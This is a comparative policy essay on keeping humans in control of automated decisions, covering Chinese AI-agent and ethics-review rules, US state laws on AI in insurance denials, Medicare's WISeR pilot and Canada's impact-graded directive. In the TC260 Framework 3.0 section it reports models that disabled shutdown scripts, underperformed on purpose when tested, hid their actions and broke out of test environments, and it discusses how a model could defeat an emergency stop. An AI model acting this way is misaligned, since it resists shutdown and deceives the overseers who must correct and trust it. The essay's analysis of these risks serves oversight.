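In May 2026 China published a document that divides up the decisions of AI agents, much as Jeong Jun-hwa wants South Korea to do. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, it distinguishes decisions that must stay under direct human control, those that users may delegate by authorisation, and those that agents may make autonomously, with users always keeping the final say. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the document as guidelines, but it could lead to binding rules in some fields because, in Sinocism's translation, it supports mandatory standards for health care, transport, media and public security.

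A notice from the industry ministry on 6 November 2026 has more force, because it is part of the licensing system for phones and other devices that connect to the telecoms network. Xinhua reports that it covers phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. According to National Business Daily, manufacturers must test that the agent works properly with the device and assess the risk of fraud. They must also report major changes and have the device retested. Each agent should also have a unique identity code, which makes its actions easier to trace.

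These controls mostly apply before the agent acts or after something has gone wrong. 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026) says the notice requires app developers to give electronically signed authorisation before agents can use their apps. This requirement stops an agent from using a banking app without the developer's consent, but doesn't make it ask the phone's owner before sending money. In the article, which the site republished from the newspaper Shanghai Securities News, Xiang Ligang, the head of an industry alliance, says the hardest problem is preventing mistakes when instructions are vague and every app looks different, and calls for mandatory independent security audits.

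### Protecting users or controlling information

Enforcement campaigns have pursued both aims. From November 2024 to February 2025, the four bodies that issued the recommendation provisions ran a campaign on platform algorithms. They told companies not to force users to choose interest tags, and not to shorten delivery times so much that accidents and traffic offences rose. In June 2025 the CAC reported that, in the first phase of another campaign, against the misuse of AI, it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and about 3,700 accounts, and had removed over 960,000 pieces of unlawful content. These figures measure removals, not how many off switches work or how many riders have obtained an explanation.

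Scholars disagree about the rules' main purpose. In Singer and Sheehan's view, the rules were first concerned with protecting existing internet censorship and later with a wider range of social harms, such as addiction and suicide. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, in a 2026 comparison of Chinese and American rules on AI companions, argues that the Chinese approach combines protecting users with promoting values. In Xin's account, American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users choose their own relationships with it, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and therefore wants designers to build social values into the system.

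Xin's account fits the companion measures well. Reminders after two hours of use and an easy exit have little to do with censorship, although the measures also ban content that departs from "socialist core values". The account fits the recommendation provisions less well, because the two aims can conflict there. When a viewer turns off recommendations, the approved content stays on the first screen.

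A draft revision of China's general rules on internet services, which the CAC published for comment in July 2026, combines the aims even more closely. According to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), it would require platforms to let people facing online abuse block particular users, turn off comments and refuse all private messages. Platforms would also have to build models that predict such abuse, limit the reach of suspicious accounts, and alert the authorities when views or comments rise sharply. These measures would help victims of harassment campaigns, but the authorities could also learn early about any subject that suddenly angered many people.

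## China's ethics and safety documents: keeping the final decision with humans

China's rules on feeds and chatbots each cover one kind of service. The general principle that humans should keep the final decision over AI comes from documents on research ethics and AI safety. Most of these documents are advisory. The exception is ethics review, which since December 2023 has required some developers to get a committee's approval before starting a project.

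### The 2021 norms

In September 2021 a state committee on AI governance published ethical norms for everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. According to the translation in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), Article 3 gives humans the right to:

- make decisions with full autonomy
- accept or reject a service that AI provides
- leave an interaction with AI at any time
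- terminate the operation of an AI system at any time

AGORA's English version of the *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses "suspend" instead of "terminate". Suspension is a weaker power because an operator can restart a suspended system.

The norms don't specify which humans hold these rights. If a hospital uses AI to read scans, a patient could reasonably refuse to have it read their own scan. But the right to stop the system can't belong to every patient, because any one of them could then switch it off for the whole hospital. It presumably belongs to the hospital or the developer. Under later articles, suppliers should give users a simple way to quit the AI mode, monitor their systems, and be ready to help others intervene. The hospital should also offer vulnerable groups an alternative where necessary, but the norms don't mention keeping a radiologist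 for everyone who refuses.

CSET points out that the document specifies no enforcement mechanism or penalties. A company that ignores it faces consequences only where a binding rule includes the same principle. The 2026 measures on companion chatbots, for example, now include the right to leave a conversation.

### How an ethics committee works

The science ministry and nine other bodies, one of them military, issued trial measures on ethics review that took effect on 1 December 2023. The measures are provisional but mandatory. They cover all of science, including animal experiments, and extend to AI a review procedure long used in medical research. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) gives the full text in English.

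An organisation that works on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics, law and the relevant science, and some people from outside the organisation. The organisation must fund the committee and let it work independently, although many members will be judging their own employer's projects.

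The project leader sends the committee a plan, an account of the ethical risks and an emergency plan. At least five members meet to discuss the application, and two-thirds of those present must approve it. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. It then checks on the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it. For projects with minimal risk, two members can do the review.

Some projects need a second review. The measures list seven kinds, four of them in biology and medicine, such as changing the genes of human embryos. The other three can involve AI:

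- systems that merge humans and computers and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness
- automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy, where there are risks to safety or personal health

For these, a provincial authority or a ministry appoints a panel of at least five outside experts, none of whom can be members of the original committee. The panel checks whether the first review was lawful and reasonable, and approval requires the votes of two-thirds of all its members. The original committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion and carries out follow-up checks about every six months.

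The 2021 norms leave humans with full power to decide. The list's entry on autonomous systems is written for cases where developers build systems that make dangerous decisions largely on their own, and it requires more people to examine these projects first. In practice, humans therefore make the final decision about whether to build the system, but not necessarily about what it does afterwards. The measures don't define "a high degree of autonomy", and the organisation's own committee decides whether a project is on the list.

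### The AI ethics measures of 2026

A separate set of measures now adapts this procedure to AI. The industry ministry published a draft in August 2025. Ten government bodies adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and the ministry announced it on 3 April. It took effect when issued. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the measures a "guideline", but many of the measures' articles impose duties.

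Article 15 lists what reviewers must focus on. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the item on controllability asks:

- whether the system can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference
- whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation
- whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies

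The article lists what reviewers should examine but sets no standard for passing. It also doesn't define "users". In a hospital, the user could be the doctor who works with the system or the patient whose treatment depends on it. A pause button might count as letting users intervene in "basic operation", even if nobody can overturn an individual result.

The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), had nearly the same wording on control as the final text but was stricter on risk assessment. Applicants would have had to assess the risks of intended use, misuse and abuse, whereas the final text mentions only the "expected application". For example, a company building a voice-cloning tool for film dubbing would clearly have had to consider telephone fraud under the draft, but under the final text it could argue that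 fraud isn't an expected application.

The final version is stricter than the draft about independence. A company without a suitable committee can hire an outside "service center" to carry out the review, but the final version forbids the same center from handling the second review, which the draft would have allowed.

It keeps the three AI entries on the list for second review, along with a large exemption. A developer may skip the second review if the system already needs registration or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and that process includes ethical requirements. Many public chatbots could qualify, but a system that controls machinery in a chemical plant probably could not unless a similar approval regime covered it.

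### What a developer must do

It would be easy to dismiss all these documents as declarations. That is fair for the norms but not for ethics review. Suppose a company wants to develop software that sets insulin doses for hospital patients without waiting for a nurse. Under the norms alone, it could write in its own policy that humans remain in control and start work the same day. Under the two sets of review measures, it must:

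1. Apply before starting, and describe its algorithms, its data sources and the ethical risks.
2. Show the committee how users can intervene, and submit monitoring and emergency plans.
3. Apply for a second review by outside experts, because the software is highly autonomous and could endanger health.
4. Register the approved project on a national platform within 30 days and report on it every year.
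5. Report any change in the risks and undergo a follow-up review about every six months.

The committee could refuse the project, or approve it only if the company adds a way for nurses to stop a dose. Either decision would change the product, which the norms cannot do.

But the measures don't require a nurse to approve each dose, and they don't give patients the right to have a nurse set it instead. People can report violations, but only the applicant can appeal the committee's decision. The review concentrates on research and development, so a hospital that buys the finished software doesn't clearly need its own review, even if it later cuts the number of nurses who could step in.

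The penalties are uncertain too. The 2023 measures treat starting without approval, going beyond the approved project and forging documents as violations. But neither set of measures contains its own fines. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, notes this about the newer set. Authorities must therefore punish violations under other laws. The 2025 draft named only the law on scientific and technological progress, while the final version adds those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. That gives authorities more options, but they still have to find a provision that fits the violation. For example, an insulin company that skipped the review but didn't mishandle any data might be hard to fine under a data law.

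The reviews are also at an early stage in practice. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme to explore ways of carrying them out in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

Ethics review covers individual projects, while a series of safety frameworks addresses the larger danger that advanced AI could escape human control altogether. The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, has released a new, non-binding version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC. The national computer emergency response centre organised the work on version 2.0, with contributions from research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

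| Version | Loss of control | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI might in future gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors |
| 2.0 (2025) | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence | A human control system at critical stages; circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations |
| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have already refused to shut down, and AI is beginning to improve itself | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

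TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) listed the danger of AI becoming uncontrollable last among its ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The closest remedy was a single sentence about emergency controls for AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety or health. The framework didn't specify who should operate these controls.

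Version 2.0 added "preventing loss of control" to the governing principles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix on trustworthy AI that opens with the human control system. The system's purpose is to ensure that "humans retain the final decision-making authority".

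That phrase could mean that a person must approve each critical step, or only that a person can override the system. These are very different requirements when a system acts thousands of times an hour. The tools for extreme situations are clearer. A circuit breaker would presumably halt the system automatically once it crosses a limit, while one-click control would let a person stop it at once.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of the problem as a defect of existing models. It cites industry reports of models that were told to shut down but changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems. The preface adds that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its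 speed and direction may exceed what humans can foresee and control.

These reports show that one-click control is useless if the model can rewrite the code behind the button. A reliable control has to be where the model cannot alter it, for example in separate equipment that cuts off the model's computing power or network access. Evaluation also gets harder, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass an inspection of its emergency stop.

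### From framework to standard to law

The frameworks matter mainly because other documents build on them. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls version 3.0 a benchmark. It is not mandatory, but regulators may follow it when they supervise AI products.

Technical standards usually follow documents like these. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but expect China to turn its text into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft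 a standard for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the framework's five risk levels, which range from low to extremely serious and depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates.

Human control will probably be harder to standardise than labelling. An inspector can see whether a video has a label, but to check whether a person really has the final decision, the inspector would need to know what information that person receives, how long they have to respond, and what happens to them if they stop a profitable system. Testing lags even on simpler matters. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, told state television that China still urgently needs routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components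 and the strength of safety guardrails.

So far the principle has moved into more detailed advice. In May 2026 TC260 issued ethics-safety guidelines for AI applications, which SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) summarises. Maintaining human control is one of three minimum requirements. Service providers should guarantee a right to opt out and set up ways to intervene in an emergency. These provisions are close to the 2021 norms, but they now come from a committee that writes technical standards, and each task is assigned to a named group. The guidelines on AI agents from the same month, which leave users the final say, also tell developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, according to The Straits Times. They list "operational loss of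 control" among the security risks.

Politics as well as engineering will determine whether the stronger proposals become binding. Sheehan and Singer observe that most of China's binding AI rules have been driven by control over politically sensitive content, and that the government still gives more weight to development than to risk. China is therefore likely to regulate chatbot content before it regulates how chatbots can be shut down.

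### Signals from the leadership in 2026

Senior officials have nevertheless begun to use the frameworks' language. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reports. In August a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.

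In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security. But he was writing about the threat that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose to China's critical information infrastructure. An emergency stop in a Chinese system would not stop those models, so his call may lead to stronger network defences before any rule on shutdown controls.

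## US health care: decisions that only a licensed professional may make

American states leave health insurers largely free to choose their software, but a growing number require a licensed clinician to make or review any refusal to pay for treatment on medical grounds. In China, by contrast, an ethics committee can stop a company from building a medical AI system, but no doctor has to approve what the system later does.

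These refusals come from *utilization review*, in which an insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that the review can happen before treatment (prior authorization), during it or afterwards. For example, a surgeon may ask an insurer to cover a knee replacement, and the insurer may refuse because the file doesn't show that the patient tried physiotherapy first. The patient can appeal, but may have to go without the surgery until the appeal is decided.

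KFF cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states, in which 84% used AI or machine learning for some task, such as prior authorization or managing chronic disease. Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, reports that insurers' denial rates ranged from 2% to 25% in 2025, though this range alone can't show whether AI makes denials more common.

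### Why states started with insurance

States already license doctors and regulate much of health insurance, so they had laws to amend and agencies to enforce them. Before AI became an issue, some states already allowed only clinicians to deny coverage on medical grounds. A California Assembly analysis lists this among the state's existing rules. According to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives, an insurer's medical director already had to sign each written denial there.

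Public anger also helped the new bills. Bloomberg Government's *Outcry Over Insurer AI Use Energizes State Bids to Crack Down* (2024) linked them partly to the discontent Americans voiced after the shooting of a senior UnitedHealth executive. The subject also appeals to both parties. The Texas Senate, for example, passed its bill 30 to 0.

### The Cigna and UnitedHealth cases

In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported on internal documents from the insurer Cigna. Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments that the company accepted for it, and company doctors then signed off on denying the mismatches in batches. According to the documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody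 lost care, and that the software didn't use AI. No court has established the figures.

In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for nursing care. They also allege that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says that the tool helps to plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. KFF reported in May 2026 that lawsuits over such algorithms were still moving through the courts.

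Even if both figures are accurate, they don't show that 90% of the denials were wrong. Out of 10,000 patients denied, 20 would appeal and at least 18 would win. The other 9,980 might have had weaker cases, or been too ill or tired to appeal. But an appeal system used by only 20 patients in 10,000 can't correct many errors, which is a good argument for having a person review each case carefully before a denial instead of after it.

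The Cigna case is harder for legislators to address because doctors signed the denials, so a law requiring only a doctor's signature would not have prevented them.

### California's SB 1120

California's law, in force since January 2025, became the model for other states. It has three main parts, and AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) gives the full text.

Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, not software, may "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. This person must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The denial sent to the treating doctor must include the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number.

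Second, the software must base its output on the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. An insurer therefore couldn't end a stroke patient's rehabilitation at day 16 just because similar patients usually go home then. The software also may not discriminate or "supplant" clinicians' decisions, and the insurer must periodically review its accuracy.

The third is enforcement. The Department of Managed Health Care supervises health plans, and the Department of Insurance supervises other health insurers. Both can inspect the software and impose a penalty for each failure, but the law doesn't set the amount. A wilful violation by a health plan is also a crime, according to the official digest in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage*.

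The law probably means that software may still approve treatment by itself but only a clinician may deny it. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a professional, which taken literally includes approvals. But that sentence refers back to a rule about denials and modifications, and other parts of the law imply that software will make determinations of some kind.

California's SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it would not help an insurer there to say, as Cigna did, that its system wasn't AI.

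### Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas

Four more states passed laws in 2025. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing for the Kansas legislature, groups them as bans on using AI to deny care, but their wording differs in important ways.

| State | What software may not do | Who must decide | Independent judgment required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds | Licensed physician or other competent professional | Not in those words, but must consider the individual case |
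| Arizona | Not mentioned | The insurer's medical director | Yes |
| Maryland | Deny, delay or modify care | Left to existing law | Not in the bill |
| Nebraska | Be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds | Physician, or a clinical peer if a non-physician made the request | Not in those words |
| Texas | Make a denial "wholly or partly" | Left to existing law | Not in the bill |

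None of the five requires a human to approve a treatment. Arizona and Texas regulate only denials, while the others also cover delays and changes, such as paying for ten physiotherapy sessions when the doctor asked for twenty.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, requires the medical director to review each denial of care individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law doesn't mention AI, though an earlier version of the bill would have banned AI from denying care. The final version may work better than a ban because it applies equally to recommendations from AI, other software and people.

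The final Texas law is harder to interpret. A draft, *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred software from suggesting a denial or assisting with one. Legislators dropped those words, so an insurer can argue that software may recommend a denial as long as a doctor makes the decision. A patient could answer that a doctor who adopts the recommendation has let the software make the decision "partly". The state insurance commissioner can audit the software at any time.

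Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) has the weakest wording on AI but the best supporting rules. Insurers must tell patients that they use AI, and may not reward or penalise reviewers based on how many denials those reviewers issue. A request counts as approved if the insurer misses the deadline. A different physician with no financial interest in the outcome must review any appeal.

The version of Maryland's *House Bill 820* (2025) that the House adopted requires insurers to check their software's performance every quarter and to report whether they used that software in their denials.

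### The laws of 2026

Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Three are in force, and the rest take effect in 2027 or 2028. Most repeat Nebraska's rule that AI may not be the only basis for a denial. Utah copied Arizona's requirement of independent medical judgment. Iowa expressly allows AI to do the first review of a request, and Georgia lets AI take part in decisions but not override the clinician, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

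Washington also requires insurers to report each year what percentage of their prior authorization denials were made with the help of AI, which is more useful for enforcement. Illinois addressed downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Software may flag a bill, but a person must make or review the change.

### Therapy

States have also reserved some treatment decisions for professionals. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe a wider move to limit AI that makes clinical decisions on its own, especially in mental health.

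Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 that limit the use of AI in mental health care. In Illinois, a licensed therapist may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but AI may not conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions by itself. A professional must review any treatment plan it drafts. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care and restricts therapists' use of AI to administrative work.

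These laws restrict AI more than the insurance laws do. An insurer's software can approve a request on its own, but an Illinois chatbot may not deliver therapy even when the client is happy with it. Colorado's 2026 law pursues the same aim by barring insurers from covering psychotherapy that AI delivers.

### Whether a signature is enough

Suppose software prepares 400 denials a day for a doctor at an insurer, each with a summary and a finished letter. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the doctor has 72 seconds for each. Does this arrangement satisfy the law?

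If a doctor signs an AI-recommended denial without opening the patient's file, the insurer clearly doesn't comply with the law in California, where the professional must consider the patient's history and circumstances, or in Arizona, which requires independent judgment rather than just a signature. The insurer would probably lose in Texas as well, since the software has in substance made the decision. The outcome in Nebraska is less clear. The insurer could argue that AI was not the "sole" basis for the denial because the doctor agreed with it, although the doctor must also have the expertise to apply clinical guidelines to the request.

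The harder case is a doctor who opens each file, reads the summary for a minute and almost always agrees with the software. A minute may be enough for a simple denial, such as one where a required scan is missing. None of the five laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases. To judge such reviews, a regulator would need to know how long files stayed open, how often doctors disagreed with the software, and whether they disagreed less as the day went on. California and Texas let regulators inspect the software, but neither law specifically requires insurers to keep these records about their doctors.

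In most cases the statutes forbid rubber-stamping, but they make it difficult to prove. Washington's annual percentage doesn't show whether it happened, because "aided by AI" includes both careful review of a good summary and careless sign-off on a stack of letters.

### The insurers' reply

Insurers argue that AI mainly speeds up approvals and that clinicians already decide medical denials. The argument has some merit, since an approval in seconds is better for a patient than one in five days and leaves doctors more time for difficult cases. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials. At least one insurer, Nebraska Blue, publicly welcomed its state's law and said it had worked with hospitals and doctors to find a consensus.

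But insurers can easily leave a pledge. *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) found that some insurers chose not to sign its update a year later. If clinicians do decide every denial with care, these laws should cost insurers very little.

Automatic approval also affects the doctor's judgment. If software approves all the easy requests, the doctor knows that every request they see is one the software didn't approve. An insurer could use the British benefits department's safeguard and include some requests that its software would have approved, without marking them, but none of the five state laws requires this.

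### Patients whom state laws don't reach

Many American workers get no protection from these laws. Large employers often pay their employees' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. ERISA, a federal statute on employee benefits, exempts these self-insured plans from most state insurance law. KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans.

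ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the government hasn't explained what this means when AI is involved. In one case, the Labor Department alleged that a large administrator had automatically denied claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity for each claim. The administrator settled and paid into a fund for patients, so no court ruled on the allegation. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, calls the patient's position "Kafka-esque" because ERISA displaces state law but offers few remedies of its own.

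The Trump administration also wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that the order cannot override them by itself.

Federal rules also govern Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's Medicare insurance. Since 2024, these plans may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review each medical denial. These requirements are close to California's and cover the kind of plan in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), declined to add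 further AI safeguards in its rule for 2026.

### Medicare's own AI pilot

In January 2026 CMS began using AI in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization. In six states, private technology companies now review requests for procedures such as spinal steroid injections under a pilot called WISeR. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes two safeguards: a human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay, an arrangement uncomfortably similar to one that Nebraska bans, in which review companies are paid according to their volume of denials.

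The first problems were mostly delays, which a rule about denials does little to prevent. In February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Zyter, the Arizona contractor, had sent no decision letters on prior authorization. CMS also questioned the pattern of denials at the Washington contractor. Genzeon took responsibility, and Zyter blamed technical faults that it said hadn't affected clinical review. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish.

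How much this harmed patients is disputed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. Cohen (2026) writes in the group's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. Hanson points out that the letters between CMS and the companies don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

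The pilot reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA, which compared the six pilot states with others over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Other targeted procedures fell by 22% in the pilot states and by 4% elsewhere. Procedures that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no significant change, which makes it likely that prior authorization caused the drop. But the effect faded in the second three months, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the procedures that weren't performed would have been wasteful. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from that of requiring permission at all.

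WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031, unless Congress ends it sooner. In June 2026 a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on 11 December.

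## Government's own use of AI in Canada and the United States: involvement graded by impact

Medicare's pilot requires a clinician to review every denial. Canada's federal government instead grades its own systems by the harm they could do, and requires more human involvement as the grade rises. A department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the resulting score determines whether the system may make decisions alone or an official must make the final decision. The White House budget office has a simpler scheme for American agencies, which separates only high-impact AI from everything else.

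Both sets of rules are for government bodies only. A Canadian bill that would have regulated private firms failed.

### Who the Canadian directive binds

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* dates from 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. It covers any tool that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, for example by determining whether they get a benefit, a permit, entry to Canada or a public service job.

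About 97 institutions must follow the directive, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits, because of the statute that created the agency. It also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces, but it covers the defence department. National security systems are exempt, though the guide encourages departments to comply as far as they safely can. The directive applies to systems from before April 2020 only after a significant change.

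Canada's directive still applies to a system when an official makes the final decision. The guide expressly covers systems that score a client, summarise a file for an officer, estimate the probability of fraud or sort applications by complexity. A department therefore can't avoid an assessment by arguing that an official really decides, whereas a lender in South Korea can argue that its model isn't high-impact because a loan officer does. Britain's model for benefit advances would almost certainly need an assessment in Canada, even though the employees who decide the flagged claims never see the score.

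The guide excludes systems that apply a rule without any judgment. Software that turns away applicants under 18, for example, is outside the directive if a regulation clearly sets that age limit. This spares departments a lot of paperwork for simple tools. But the software can still refuse an eligible person if the department has the wrong birth date on file, and the directive doesn't require anyone to have considered that risk.

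### The questionnaire and the four levels

The questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. A department completes the assessment when it starts to design a system and again before launch, and must publish the final results.

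*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Government of Canada, 2025) gives the wording of the questions. Some are factual, such as whether the system uses personal information or whether it will replace an official or only assist one. Others call for judgment. For example, the department must rate the possible effect on people's economic interests as little to none, moderate, high or very high, and explain its choice. The people answering usually want the project to go ahead, which gives them a reason to choose "moderate". The mitigation questions cover consultations, data quality, audit trails, appeals and privacy.

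Each answer carries points, and the department's score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the system's level. Level I covers scores up to 25% and is for decisions that should have little effect on anyone. Level II, for moderate effects, goes up to 50%, and Level III, for serious effects, goes up to 75%. Level IV, for the gravest effects, covers anything higher.

A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it is incautious for risk questions, because a department that hasn't looked into a danger gets a lower risk score than one that has found it.

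The level determines what the department must do. These are the requirements at the two ends of the scale in the directive's 2023 wording:

| Requirement | Level I | Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | None required | Humans can intervene at set points, and a human makes the final decision |
| Peer review | None | At least two qualified experts, or publication of the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal |
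| Notice | None | Plain-language notice through every service channel, plus published documentation about the system |
| Explanation | A general, published explanation of common results | An individual explanation with every refusal of a benefit or service |
| Staff training | None | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

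A human must make the final decision at Level III and above. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. Notice to the public begins at Level II, and so does peer review, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms. The department's most senior official must approve a Level III system. Under the secretariat's 2026 guidance, both peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the impact level.

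At every impact level, the department must give people whatever means of challenging the decision are already available to them. This makes existing appeals easier to find, but it doesn't create a right to contest decisions where a program has no appeal, or require a human to hear the challenge.

### A housing benefit close to the line

Suppose a department wants software to decide who is eligible for a housing benefit. The maximum scores below are official, but the department's scores are invented for this example.

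| Risk area | Maximum | Department's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 169 | 92 |

The raw score is 92 out of 169, or 54%, which is Level III. But a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77) may deduct 15% from its raw score.

If the department has 61 mitigation points, it gets no deduction. The system's score stays at 54%, which is Level III, so an official must make the final decision on every application.

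If it has 62, it deducts 13.8 points from 92, which leaves 78.2. That is 46% of the maximum, which puts the system in Level II and allows the software to approve and refuse families by itself.

Because of a single point, an official is no longer involved in any case. The department might have earned that point with a better audit trail or possibly by consulting one more outside group. There is a good argument for some discount, because a well-tested system with accurate data should make fewer mistakes and so needs less checking. But the discount doesn't make a wrong refusal any less serious for a family that can't pay its rent, and granting all of it at one cut-off is a crude way to reward careful work. If the discount grew gradually with the mitigation score, departments would have less reason to focus on gaining the last point.

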